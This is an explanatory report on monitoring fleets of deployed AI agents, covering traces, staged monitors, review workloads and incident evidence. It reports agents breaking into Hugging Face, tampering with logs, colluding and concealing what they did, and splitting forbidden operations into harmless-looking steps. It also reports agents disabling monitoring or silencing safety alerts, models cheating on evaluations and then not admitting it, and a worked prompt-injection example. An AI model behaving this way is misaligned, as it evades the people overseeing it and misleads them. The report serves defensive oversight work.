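# Monitoring fleets of deployed AI agents across jurisdictions

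## What is a fleet of AI agents, and who can see what it does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with little human direction of each step. Agency comes in degrees. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send is barely an agent, whereas a system that reads the inbox, looks up the customer's file, writes the reply and sends it clearly is one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count a bare language model as an agent. The model becomes one through scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it memory, a planning routine and access to tools, and calls it repeatedly until the task ends.

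A fleet is a group of agents that one organisation runs at the same time, often on the same underlying model. Each agent leaves a trace, an ordered record of its inputs, reasoning and actions during a task. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads traces or proposed actions and flags suspicious ones.

A hypothetical bank in Frankfurt runs 1,000 agents that onboard new clients by checking identity documents, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The clients are in Germany, the United States, Singapore and China, and the team that monitors the agents is in Frankfurt. An American company hosts the model in the United States, except for the Chinese business, where the bank uses a local model. Each agent takes 500 actions a day, so the fleet takes 500,000. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per action and worked eight hours a day without a break, the bank would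 need about 520 reviewers to check every action once. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) also uses client onboarding at a bank to explain why keeping and processing a record of every step becomes impractical.

### How common fleets are

Surveys of agent use give very different results, mostly because they ask different questions. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reports that 79 percent of respondents had agents in production, but only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently across functions. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June, 40 percent of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and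 colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Across the whole sample, no more than 12 percent were scaling agents in any single function. Deloitte used a stricter measure in its survey of 501 American business leaders, and only 15 percent had reached what it calls scaled, orchestrated deployment, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

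The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) describes a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, which is the closest thing to a count of deployed agents. Nine percent said their organisation ran more than 500 agents, which would put the invented bank in roughly the top tenth. That figure is uncertain because Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned the survey, and many firms have no reliable inventory to count from. Only 10 percent of the same officers thought they could reliably find and contain a misbehaving agent within one to two hours, which may be the more revealing result. In a survey of large British businesses that IT Brief New Zealand covered, 23 percent of chief information officers said they could monitor all their agents in real time.

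The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, has also grown. Srikumar and Nguyen put it at 27 percent in November 2024 and 65 percent in February 2026.

### Why a fleet is unlike a workforce or a server

A bank supervises its staff by reviewing their work from time to time, rewarding good results and dismissing those who cheat. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines these methods through the economics of principal-agent problems, the study of what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another. He doubts that the methods carry over to AI agents, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at a speed and scale no workforce matches. In the invented fleet, an error rate of one action per thousand would produce 500 wrong actions a day, and about 15,000 would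 accumulate before a monthly review of the kind that suits a clerk.

Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike human clerks, whose mistakes vary. Chan and colleagues point out that agents with a common component can share its vulnerabilities and ways of failing. If the bank's model takes a valid type of Singaporean document for an expired one, every agent that meets the document may reject it. Similarly, an attacker's instruction hidden in an uploaded file that deceives one agent will probably deceive the others. Agents at different companies can also share these weaknesses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. It notes one advantage of this, which is that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Supervisors benefit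 similarly, because a fault found in one agent suggests where else to look. However, two agents on the same model can behave differently because they have different tools and instructions.

Some problems appear only when many agents act at once. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves data or money rapidly between organisations. This may be harmless when one agent does it, but vast numbers doing it at the same time could crash a server or a market. A monitor that checks each trace separately would miss the problem.

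Agents can also start other agents. A sub-agent may be a copy of its parent or a more specialised system, and it can malfunction or be attacked independently. Stopping the parent does not necessarily stop the sub-agent. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was a lack of methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If so, the bank's figure of 1,000 agents is a minimum.

Tools that monitor ordinary software also help less than one might expect. In an interview for TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum argued that IT departments keep inventories of servers, applications and users, and that an agent is none of these. Baum has an interest in the matter because his company, Roval, sells agent-governance software. An agent may use an employee's credentials 200 times an hour. He said the hardest agents to see are those that come with purchased software,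 where many are active by default. Others keep running because a developer built them as a side project, changed jobs and forgot to turn them off.

### Who sees what

Several organisations share responsibility for an agent. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work and is responsible for how it is used. The user gives it instructions, the compute provider supplies the hardware, and the tool provider runs an outside service that the agent calls, such as a credit bureau.

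Chan and colleagues say the deployer sees the most, since whoever runs an agent receives its inputs and outputs by default. But they also use "deployer" for a company that only serves a model to others. In a case like the bank's, the bank runs the agent and the American company runs the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists what the model's host observes: the text that goes into and comes out of each call, the time and the account. The host does not observe the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world.

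| Party | In the invented fleet | Can observe | Cannot ordinarily observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | The American model company | Every call to the model, and the account behind it | What the bank's software did with the answer; anything the bank removed before the call |
| Deployer | The bank | The agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | The inside of the model; what an outside service does with a request |
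| User | An onboarding officer who assigns a case | Their own instructions, the result, and any steps the interface displays | The remainder of the trace; other officers' agents |
| Compute provider | The cloud company whose machines run the agents | How much computing a customer uses, and when | Which of that computing belongs to agents, and for what purpose |
| Tool provider | The credit bureau | Requests to its own service, and its replies | The goal behind a request; the agent's other actions |

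The deployer's advantage is smaller in practice when it buys the agent ready-made. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products they studied provide detailed traces with visible reasoning, while 12 provide either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the customer reaches a usage limit. Businesses can configure their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, but Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use them, and customers cannot inspect the model's behaviour. *IBM study finds AI agents raising governance stakes* reports that two-thirds of the technology chiefs in an IBM survey said they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control.

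Data-protection law sorts these parties differently, by who decides why and how personal data are used. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The party that decides is the controller, and a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. The invented bank's traces are full of personal data, such as passports and credit files. The bank is the controller, and the American host is a processor as long as it handles the data only for the bank. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, judge conduct or enforce the result, and also the territory where that authority applies. The trace of one Singaporean client's application may concern three jurisdictions even before anyone in Frankfurt opens it.

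### When two companies' agents meet

Suppose a corporate client in Singapore uses its own agent to answer the bank's questions. The bank's agent asks for a list of the company's owners, and the reply leaves one out. The bank's trace contains the question, the reply and its own agent's reasoning. Only the client's trace could show whether the client's agent misread the register, obeyed an instruction to omit the name, or was misled by planted text. The client cannot see why the bank's agent asked or what it did with the answer. Each side's model host also holds a partial record. Even if both companies use the same host, it keeps their records under separate accounts with nothing to connect them.

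Chocron and colleagues call the general problem an observability gap. Their main illustration is a 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

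The proposed remedy is a canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, might put a unique reference number in a support message, then ask the model's host to search its logs for that number within a narrow time window. A match identifies the account behind the agent. In tests, this worked almost perfectly with operators who were not trying to hide. Other operators may rewrite incoming text to strip out markers. To identify them, the signal has to be part of the content the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, so that removing it also spoils the agent's work. The method requires a host that keeps logs and cooperates, and it identifies the account behind one side of an encounter without producing a joint record of the whole exchange.

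### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues group the ways of making agents visible into three categories. One is the agent identifier, which shows that an agent is taking part in an interaction, or which agent it is. It can be as simple as a header on a request to an outside service. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can read it and whether it points to a particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's permissions, tools, deployer and safety test results. With such a header, the credit bureau could tell the bank's agents from the bank's human staff and report a fault to the right place.

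Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of 30 AI agents publish stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website could use to verify them, and 6 explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens, so the deployer or a tool provider can block an action or pause it for approval. Software has to do most of this work. It typically uses staged monitoring, in which a check that needs few resources covers everything and more intensive checks follow up on what it flags. Chan and colleagues consider real-time monitoring best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as bans on certain tools, bans on leaking sensitive information, and spending caps, because the decision must be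 immediate. They also stress that it doesn't require anyone to store what the monitor reads, which matters to customers who refuse to have their data logged.

Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. Investigators can use them to answer questions that nobody could have answered at the time. If the invented bank's agents turned down applicants of one nationality slightly too often, each refusal might look defensible by itself, and the pattern would be visible only in months of records. Logs can range from brief summaries to records of every step. More detailed logs are more useful to investigators, but they are also more expensive and reveal more about the people in them. This privacy objection applies to all three categories.

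### Agents on the user's own hardware

All of this is easiest when an identifiable company serves the agent or its model. But anyone can download an open model and run an agent on rented machines or their own computer. If the bank did this with its Chinese model, it would see more of what the agent does, because every call would stay on its systems. Outsiders would lose the second record that a model host keeps, and the canary method would fail, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge by limiting it to hosted models. The bank is itself an outsider when an employee runs a private agent on a laptop.

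Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers and tool providers could also help. A compute provider can notice a very large deployment from the resources it uses, and could ask the customer for proof that identifiers or logs are in place. This would miss small deployments and those on the user's own hardware. Tool providers could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier, wherever those agents run, but this only works if the agents use the interface built for software. An agent can avoid the check by using the ordinary website as a person would, and this becomes harder to detect as agents improve. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that services in high-risk fields might require proof that a human is present, though they acknowledge that an agent could forge or steal the documents.

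## How can software watch thousands of agents at once?

Software can watch a large fleet if it records every action in a consistent form, runs a quick check on each one, and saves slower checks and human attention for the few that look suspicious. Suppose one of the invented bank's agents is handling an application from a company in Singapore. The client has uploaded an extract from the company register, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the directors' passports to an outside address for verification. The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and prepares to upload the scans.

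### Recording the action

The bank's software writes the proposed upload to the agent's trace before anything leaves the bank. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a format that records an agent's operations and their outcomes, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanges with outside resources. In this format, the bank's trace would contain the register extract with its hidden sentence, what the agent concluded from it, and the upload command with its destination.

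The agent must not be able to edit this record. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. Zhang and colleagues keep the record in an isolated, append-only log, so agents can send new events but cannot read or change old ones. This still can't prevent an agent from writing misleading reasoning.

The bank can record actions in the agent's own software or at a proxy, a gateway through which every tool call has to pass. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the company Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through such a proxy. A proxy records calls that the agent's software fails to report, but it doesn't record the agent's reasoning between them.

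Monitoring software can only check what the trace records. The test data Zhang and colleagues used recorded browser clicks by element number, without the text of the button or link, so their first check could not tell what the agent had clicked.

### A common format for traces

The bank's American and Chinese models may run on different software that describes the same kind of action in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions that give records of these actions common names. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a single call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for operations on agents. Spans can nest, so a sub-agent's work appears beneath that of the agent that started it. According to Red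 Hat, which sells software for running agents, any compatible monitoring platform can read traces in this format.

The conventions are still unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider's name, and version 1.41 split the record of calling an agent into two kinds (Greptime, 2026). If one of the bank's rules still searched for the old AI system field, it would find nothing in newer traces, and the bank might mistake the lack of results for good behaviour.

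Common names also don't specify how much to record. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to cover which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, along with who may read the trace and how long the company keeps it.

### Two checks before the upload

The first check has to use little enough computation to run on everything. Zhang and colleagues use fixed rules. Some match a single action, such as a command that fits a known pattern, while others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the trace followed by an attempt to send data out. The passport upload matches a sequence rule. Rules like these add almost no delay. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that a monitor that makes no model calls took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time. However, that monitor detects only execution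 errors.

Writing good rules by hand is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model revise them. It began with a rule that sent every action capable of changing something or sending information out to the second check. In each round it looked at harmful runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged, and proposed new rules and new instructions for the second check. The system kept a revision only if it raised the score

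J = TPR − FPR − λ(C/C₀)

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the average cost of the second check per run, C₀ is that cost under the starting rules, and λ is the weight given to cost. They set λ at 0.1, so halving the cost was worth as much as catching another 5 percent of the harmful runs.

A small model, or one that answers without reasoning first, can also do the first check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files without a model checking these actions. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits later. A model checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.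 The same model reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, only if its first answer is to block.

The second check in Zhang and colleagues' system is a language model that reads the task description and the recent part of the trace. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records behind it. In the bank's case, it could trace the upload to the sentence in the register extract and find that the address does not appear in the bank's own instructions. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a simpler design that gives the model one action with no history and blocks the action if its suspicion score is 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the history, an upload that the bank requested can look just like one that an attacker requested. The *ORBIT* system logs every score, so its operators can later work out what a different threshold would have blocked.

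Designers disagree about how much of the trace the second check should read. Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision and keeps text planted in a document away from the monitor. The monitor would never see the hidden sentence in the register extract, but it could still block the upload because no user had asked for it. However, it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as an account number, or made it up. Zhang and colleagues include the agent's reasoning and shorten only ordinary tool output, which gives the monitor more evidence about why the agent acted but also exposes it to more persuasion. Anthropic says its monitor performed worse in its own tests when it also read the explanations and tool results, which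 is some evidence for showing the monitor less, at least for coding agents that exceed their instructions.

### What a reviewer can do

If the upload still looks suspicious after the second check, a person reviews it along with the verdict and the records behind it. This case is easy because the reviewer can see that the address does not belong to the bank, but others need more expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer of client onboarding may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

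Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers rejected about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for automated approval, and its testers were approving individual steps of a coding task rather than studying cases that software had already selected. Still, the result suggests the bank should keep the queue short.

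The mildest response is to block the upload and tell the agent why, so that it can continue the application some other way. Anthropic's system stops the agent and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Zhang and colleagues terminate an agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. The bank could also pause the agent while a reviewer decides.

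Revoking access goes further because it cancels the credentials that let the agent open client files or send data out. It would also stop any sub-agents that use the same credentials. Finally, the bank can notify the people responsible for other agents, since other applications may contain the same hidden sentence. They could then carry out a retrospective review, a search of stored traces for misconduct missed when it happened.

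Sub-agents need their own checks. A sub-agent receives its parent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task that no user wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the parent hands it over. It also reviews the sub-agent's whole history when the work comes back, in case a document the sub-agent read had corrupted it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the bank responds. If the bank blocks an acceptable action, the agent loses one attempt and usually finds another way, but terminating the agent ends the whole task.

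### Before the action or after it

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. If the second check took four seconds and the bank ran it on all 500 of an agent's daily actions, the agent would wait 33 minutes a day. If the first check sent only 1 percent of those actions to the second, the agent would wait 20 seconds a day. Waiting for a person takes much longer, though the agent can often work on another application in the meantime.

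Checking an action after it happens causes no delay and can use the whole trace, including the outcome, but any harm continues until someone notices. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. If the bank's fleet worked around the clock, it would perform about 42,000 actions in that time.

It therefore makes sense to check an action beforehand if nobody can undo it. The bank cannot recall passports once a stranger has them, so the upload should wait for approval. A badly worded internal note can go ahead, because a later check can correct it.

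The two kinds of check also fail differently. If a check before the action breaks down, the bank must either stop the agents or let them continue unchecked. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when the model behind their second check refused to read some traces containing harmful material. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag. For recording, by contrast, an engineering article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) recommends that agents never wait for the tracing system. If that system goes down, the company loses records but its service stays up. That makes sense for finding bugs, but a bank that may have to prove what its agents did could reasonably prefer to stop them when recording fails.

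### Five harmful actions among 500,000

Suppose that 5 of the invented fleet's 500,000 daily actions are harmful. The base rate, which is the frequency of harm before any check, is then 1 in 100,000. The first check catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The second check catches 90 percent of the harmful actions it receives and passes on 2 percent of the false alarms.

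| Point in the process | Harmful actions | Acceptable actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 5 | 499,995 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 4.5 | about 5,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | about 4 | about 100 | 3.9% |

People then review about 104 cases a day, of which about 4 are real. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 17 hours, so the bank needs a little more than two full-time reviewers instead of the 520 it would need to check every action. About one harmful action a day gets through.

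Both checks are fairly accurate, but acceptable actions are so much more common than harmful ones that about 25 of every 26 cases reaching a reviewer are false alarms. The workload therefore depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If the first check wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of acceptable actions instead of 1 percent, reviewers would get about 14 cases a day, and 4 would still be real. Raising its catch rate from 90 to 99 percent would barely change the number of cases and would find less than one more harmful action every two days.

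The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. The bank would probably have measured the second check's 2 percent false-alarm rate on an ordinary mix of actions, but here the check receives only actions that already look suspicious. If the bank started using a new outside service to verify passports, a legitimate upload to it could set off both checks for the same reason. If the second check sent reviewers 20 percent of the first check's false alarms, they would get about 1,000 cases a day and need 167 hours to read them. In the worst case, it would send them all 5,000.

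Dependence has much less effect on how many harmful actions the bank catches. Reviewers could see up to 4.5 harmful actions a day if both checks recognise the same obvious cases, and would see 4 if each check tends to miss what the other catches. In either case, the second check cannot catch actions the first one missed, because it never receives them.

Anthropic's two stages use the same model and almost the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The company tested them together and found that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and that 0.4 percent were still flagged after both. The bank should likewise test its second check on the actions its first check flags, instead of multiplying rates from separate tests.

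The harmful actions may also be related. If the same hidden sentence causes all five, the checks may catch all five or none. The checks still catch about four a day on average, but the chance of missing all five rises from about 1 in 4,000 to 19 percent.

### Why random sampling misses rare failures

The bank could instead have people read a random 1 percent of actions, or 5,000 a day. That is as many as the first check flags, but the sample would include a harmful action on only about one day in 20. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network engineers may log only 1 in every 1,000 packets. At that rate, the bank would wait about 200 days on average to see one harmful action. Random sampling works much better for common failures. If one action in a thousand contained an ordinary error, a 1 percent sample would include about five errors a day.

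Sampling by risk means reviewing a larger share of the actions where harm is likely or would be serious. Suppose 10,000 of the fleet's daily actions send data out, change permissions or approve a client, and these include four of the five harmful ones. Reading half of them takes the same 5,000 reviews and finds two harmful actions a day on average, 40 times as many as the random sample. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend dividing agents into tiers on similar grounds, with much closer monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They say engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor.

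Sampling by risk depends on someone knowing where the risk is. A small random sample of unflagged actions can reveal a common type of failure that nobody expected, but it is likely to miss rare ones. About one harmful action a day gets past the bank's checks, and a reviewer who read 500 random actions a day would find one roughly every three years. Planting known attacks is a quicker way to test the checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work.

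### Patterns across the fleet

Greenblatt reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the same unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Comparing traces would show hundreds of supposedly separate agents using the board, while a single trace would show only one agent's visits.

One approach is to compare groups of agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) has a language model summarise each action without the details of the task, then places the summaries on a map where similar actions are close together. For each group of agents, the tool calculates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. Reviewers start where the difference is largest. On a coding test called Commit0, this revealed that one model looked through a project's history unusually often.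 It was copying the original answers from that history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

Zhong and colleagues found that their method needed 6 to 23 times less review than random sampling to find a confirmed problem. The method can also find things that a model judge overlooks. A judge shown a similar action from another test called it routine until the researchers gave the judge the report of the problem. But a difference is not proof of misconduct, and the bank's agents for Chinese clients might stand out only because they handle different documents.

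Comparing agents with each other fails when they all change together, which is likely if they share a model. The bank then needs a baseline from the agents' past behavior. Suppose it normally rejects 12 of 400 Singaporean applications a day (3 percent), but rejects 36 after a model update. The increase of 24 is about seven times the usual random variation (the standard deviation), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if the agents were unfair from the beginning, the baseline would include that unfairness and nothing would stand out.

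Simple measures can serve as baselines too. The CNCF article recommends an alert when one session costs several times an agent's recent average, because an agent stuck in a loop uses up money quickly. *Agent Fleet Observability*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, suggests breaking down failures by tool, model version and prompt version, so that operators can see whether failures share a cause. It also proposes an alert when the 95th percentile of tokens used per run, the level that only 5 percent of runs exceed, rises by more than 30 percent within an hour. The post reports no controlled test of that threshold, so a company would need to adjust it to its own fleet.

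Once an alert goes off, someone has to find the cause. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses some AI agents to read a sample of traces and suggest explanations, and others to test each explanation against every trace. After reading ten rejected applications, the bank might suspect that its agents misread a new passport design. Checking all the applications would show whether the design is more common among the rejections, and would help the bank avoid basing its explanation on a few memorable cases.

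Coordination between agents is harder to detect because it need not involve any messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseer agents that look for suspiciously stable patterns in prices, bids or resource use. The overseers could respond by slowing the agents down, adding some randomness to their choices or calling in a person.

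Agents can also hide a code in messages that look innocent. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where, in some cases, the first letter of one seller's message told another whether to lower its price. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages found no collusion in any of 50 markets, while one that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion. Denamganaï's alternative rewords a message from stored logs and replays the recipient's prompt, then does the same with an uninvolved agent as the recipient. If only the intended partner reacts to the exact wording, the message probably carries a code. The test misses codes that depend on a message's meaning, and it cannot detect agents that collude because they share a reward.

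## What does automated monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Automated monitoring catches misconduct that people overlook, but measuring how much it misses is much harder. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published the results of a monitor on its own coding agents and an account of its agents breaking into another company.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. These agents can reach some company systems and read the code behind the company's safeguards, and a few have tried to change them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads a whole session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns the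 session a category and a severity and alerts staff to serious cases, and people see only the sessions it flags.

OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them triggered by staff testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan.

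In one session, an agent that got an "access denied" error tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split a forbidden operation into steps that each looked harmless, then gave up and found a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. A monitor that judges one action at a time, like the one in *ORBIT*, could easily have missed the pattern.

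The monitor covered over 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. Even 0.1 percent of 10 million sessions would be 10,000, and agents on unusual set-ups may also have unusual permissions. The percentage excludes everything except internal coding, so it leaves out the evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident took place.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported. So the monitor catches at least what attentive users notice, and a company relying on users alone would miss some cases. But this doesn't establish the monitor's miss rate, because employees only report what they can see. They will notice a deleted file, but misconduct hidden well enough to evade the monitor would probably escape their notice too. The number of reports also matters. If employees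 had filed 30 reports, and these were a random sample of all misconduct, a monitor that missed 10 percent of misconduct would still have about a 4 percent chance of flagging all 30.

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in real traffic. Its latest monitor got a perfect score in company tests where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that these tests are easier for the monitor than real use in several ways.

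### The Hugging Face incident

This monitor had been running for months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and went looking for the solutions online. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board took part in the attack. Besides trying to tamper with logs, the agents worked together to conceal what they had done, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

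The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had received warnings since May.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not grasp the board's existence or significance in early July |
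| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
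| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

Detection was weak because no monitor was checking these agents' traces for misconduct as they worked. The warnings came from ordinary security tools, a crashed service and a team that happened to notice something odd. OpenAI's products use an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's actions, but the company had not used it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on some of the recorded activity, the reviewer flagged many dangerous actions.

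The failure to escalate seems at least as serious. By 27 June, people in two parts of the company had seen the message board. Neither sighting led OpenAI to stop the agents, and the leaders who could have connected the two sightings did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI has since tested a larger monitoring system by replaying the records of the incident. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, and a replay cannot show what people would have done with the alert.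 The test continued after the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach.

An incident in September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. Agents in 10 of 122 runs of one test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The first sign again came from ordinary security monitoring, which has the advantage of not depending on anything the agent writes about itself.

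### Five kinds of miss

Monitoring failed at different points in these cases, and a company that wants fewer misses has to know where its own monitoring fails. A better monitor helps only if it receives the evidence and a person acts on what it finds.

| Kind of miss | Example in the invented fleet | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | An agent rejects a client, and the trace contains no reason | Recording that does not depend on the agent's own account |
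| Never shown to the monitor | A sub-agent runs outside the bank's monitored systems | An inventory of agents, and a rule that ends any process without a monitor |
| Not recognised | The monitor takes an upload of passports for a routine identity check | A better monitor, more context, and tests with planted attacks |
| Wrongly cleared by a person | A tired reviewer approves the upload because most alerts are false | Fewer false alarms, and clear authority to stop an agent |
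| Visible only across the group | Agents reject one nationality slightly too often | Comparison of many traces |

AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. Some left little evidence in their reasoning because they wrote almost none at the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, the models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

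In several cases, an agent at OpenAI started a new workload with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the new workload, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI now checks for attempts to disable monitoring and plans to terminate any workload that lacks the required monitoring.

A monitor can also detect a problem without the alert reaching anyone. In one of two cases in October, an OpenAI agent misread an instruction not to send messages as applying to safety alerts too, and had the alerts silenced. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered both cases on the day they happened. Neither was severe enough on OpenAI's scale to stop the agents automatically. A bank could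 guard against such silent failures by sending a harmless test alert every hour and checking that it arrives.

The alert of 27 June is an example of human error in clearing a case. The security tool worked and staff found the cause, but they misjudged how serious it was. Such errors can undo much of the gain from better tools. In the invented fleet, about four harmful actions a day reach reviewers. If reviewers wrongly cleared a quarter of them, the bank would catch about one fewer a day. That loss is more than twice the gain from raising the first check's catch rate from 90 to 99 percent.

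The message board is the clearest case of misconduct that is visible only when looking at the group as a whole. One of the first notes on it was a request for a missing file, which by itself might look like an odd but harmless attempt to finish a task. OpenAI later used what it had learned to review millions of stored runs.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

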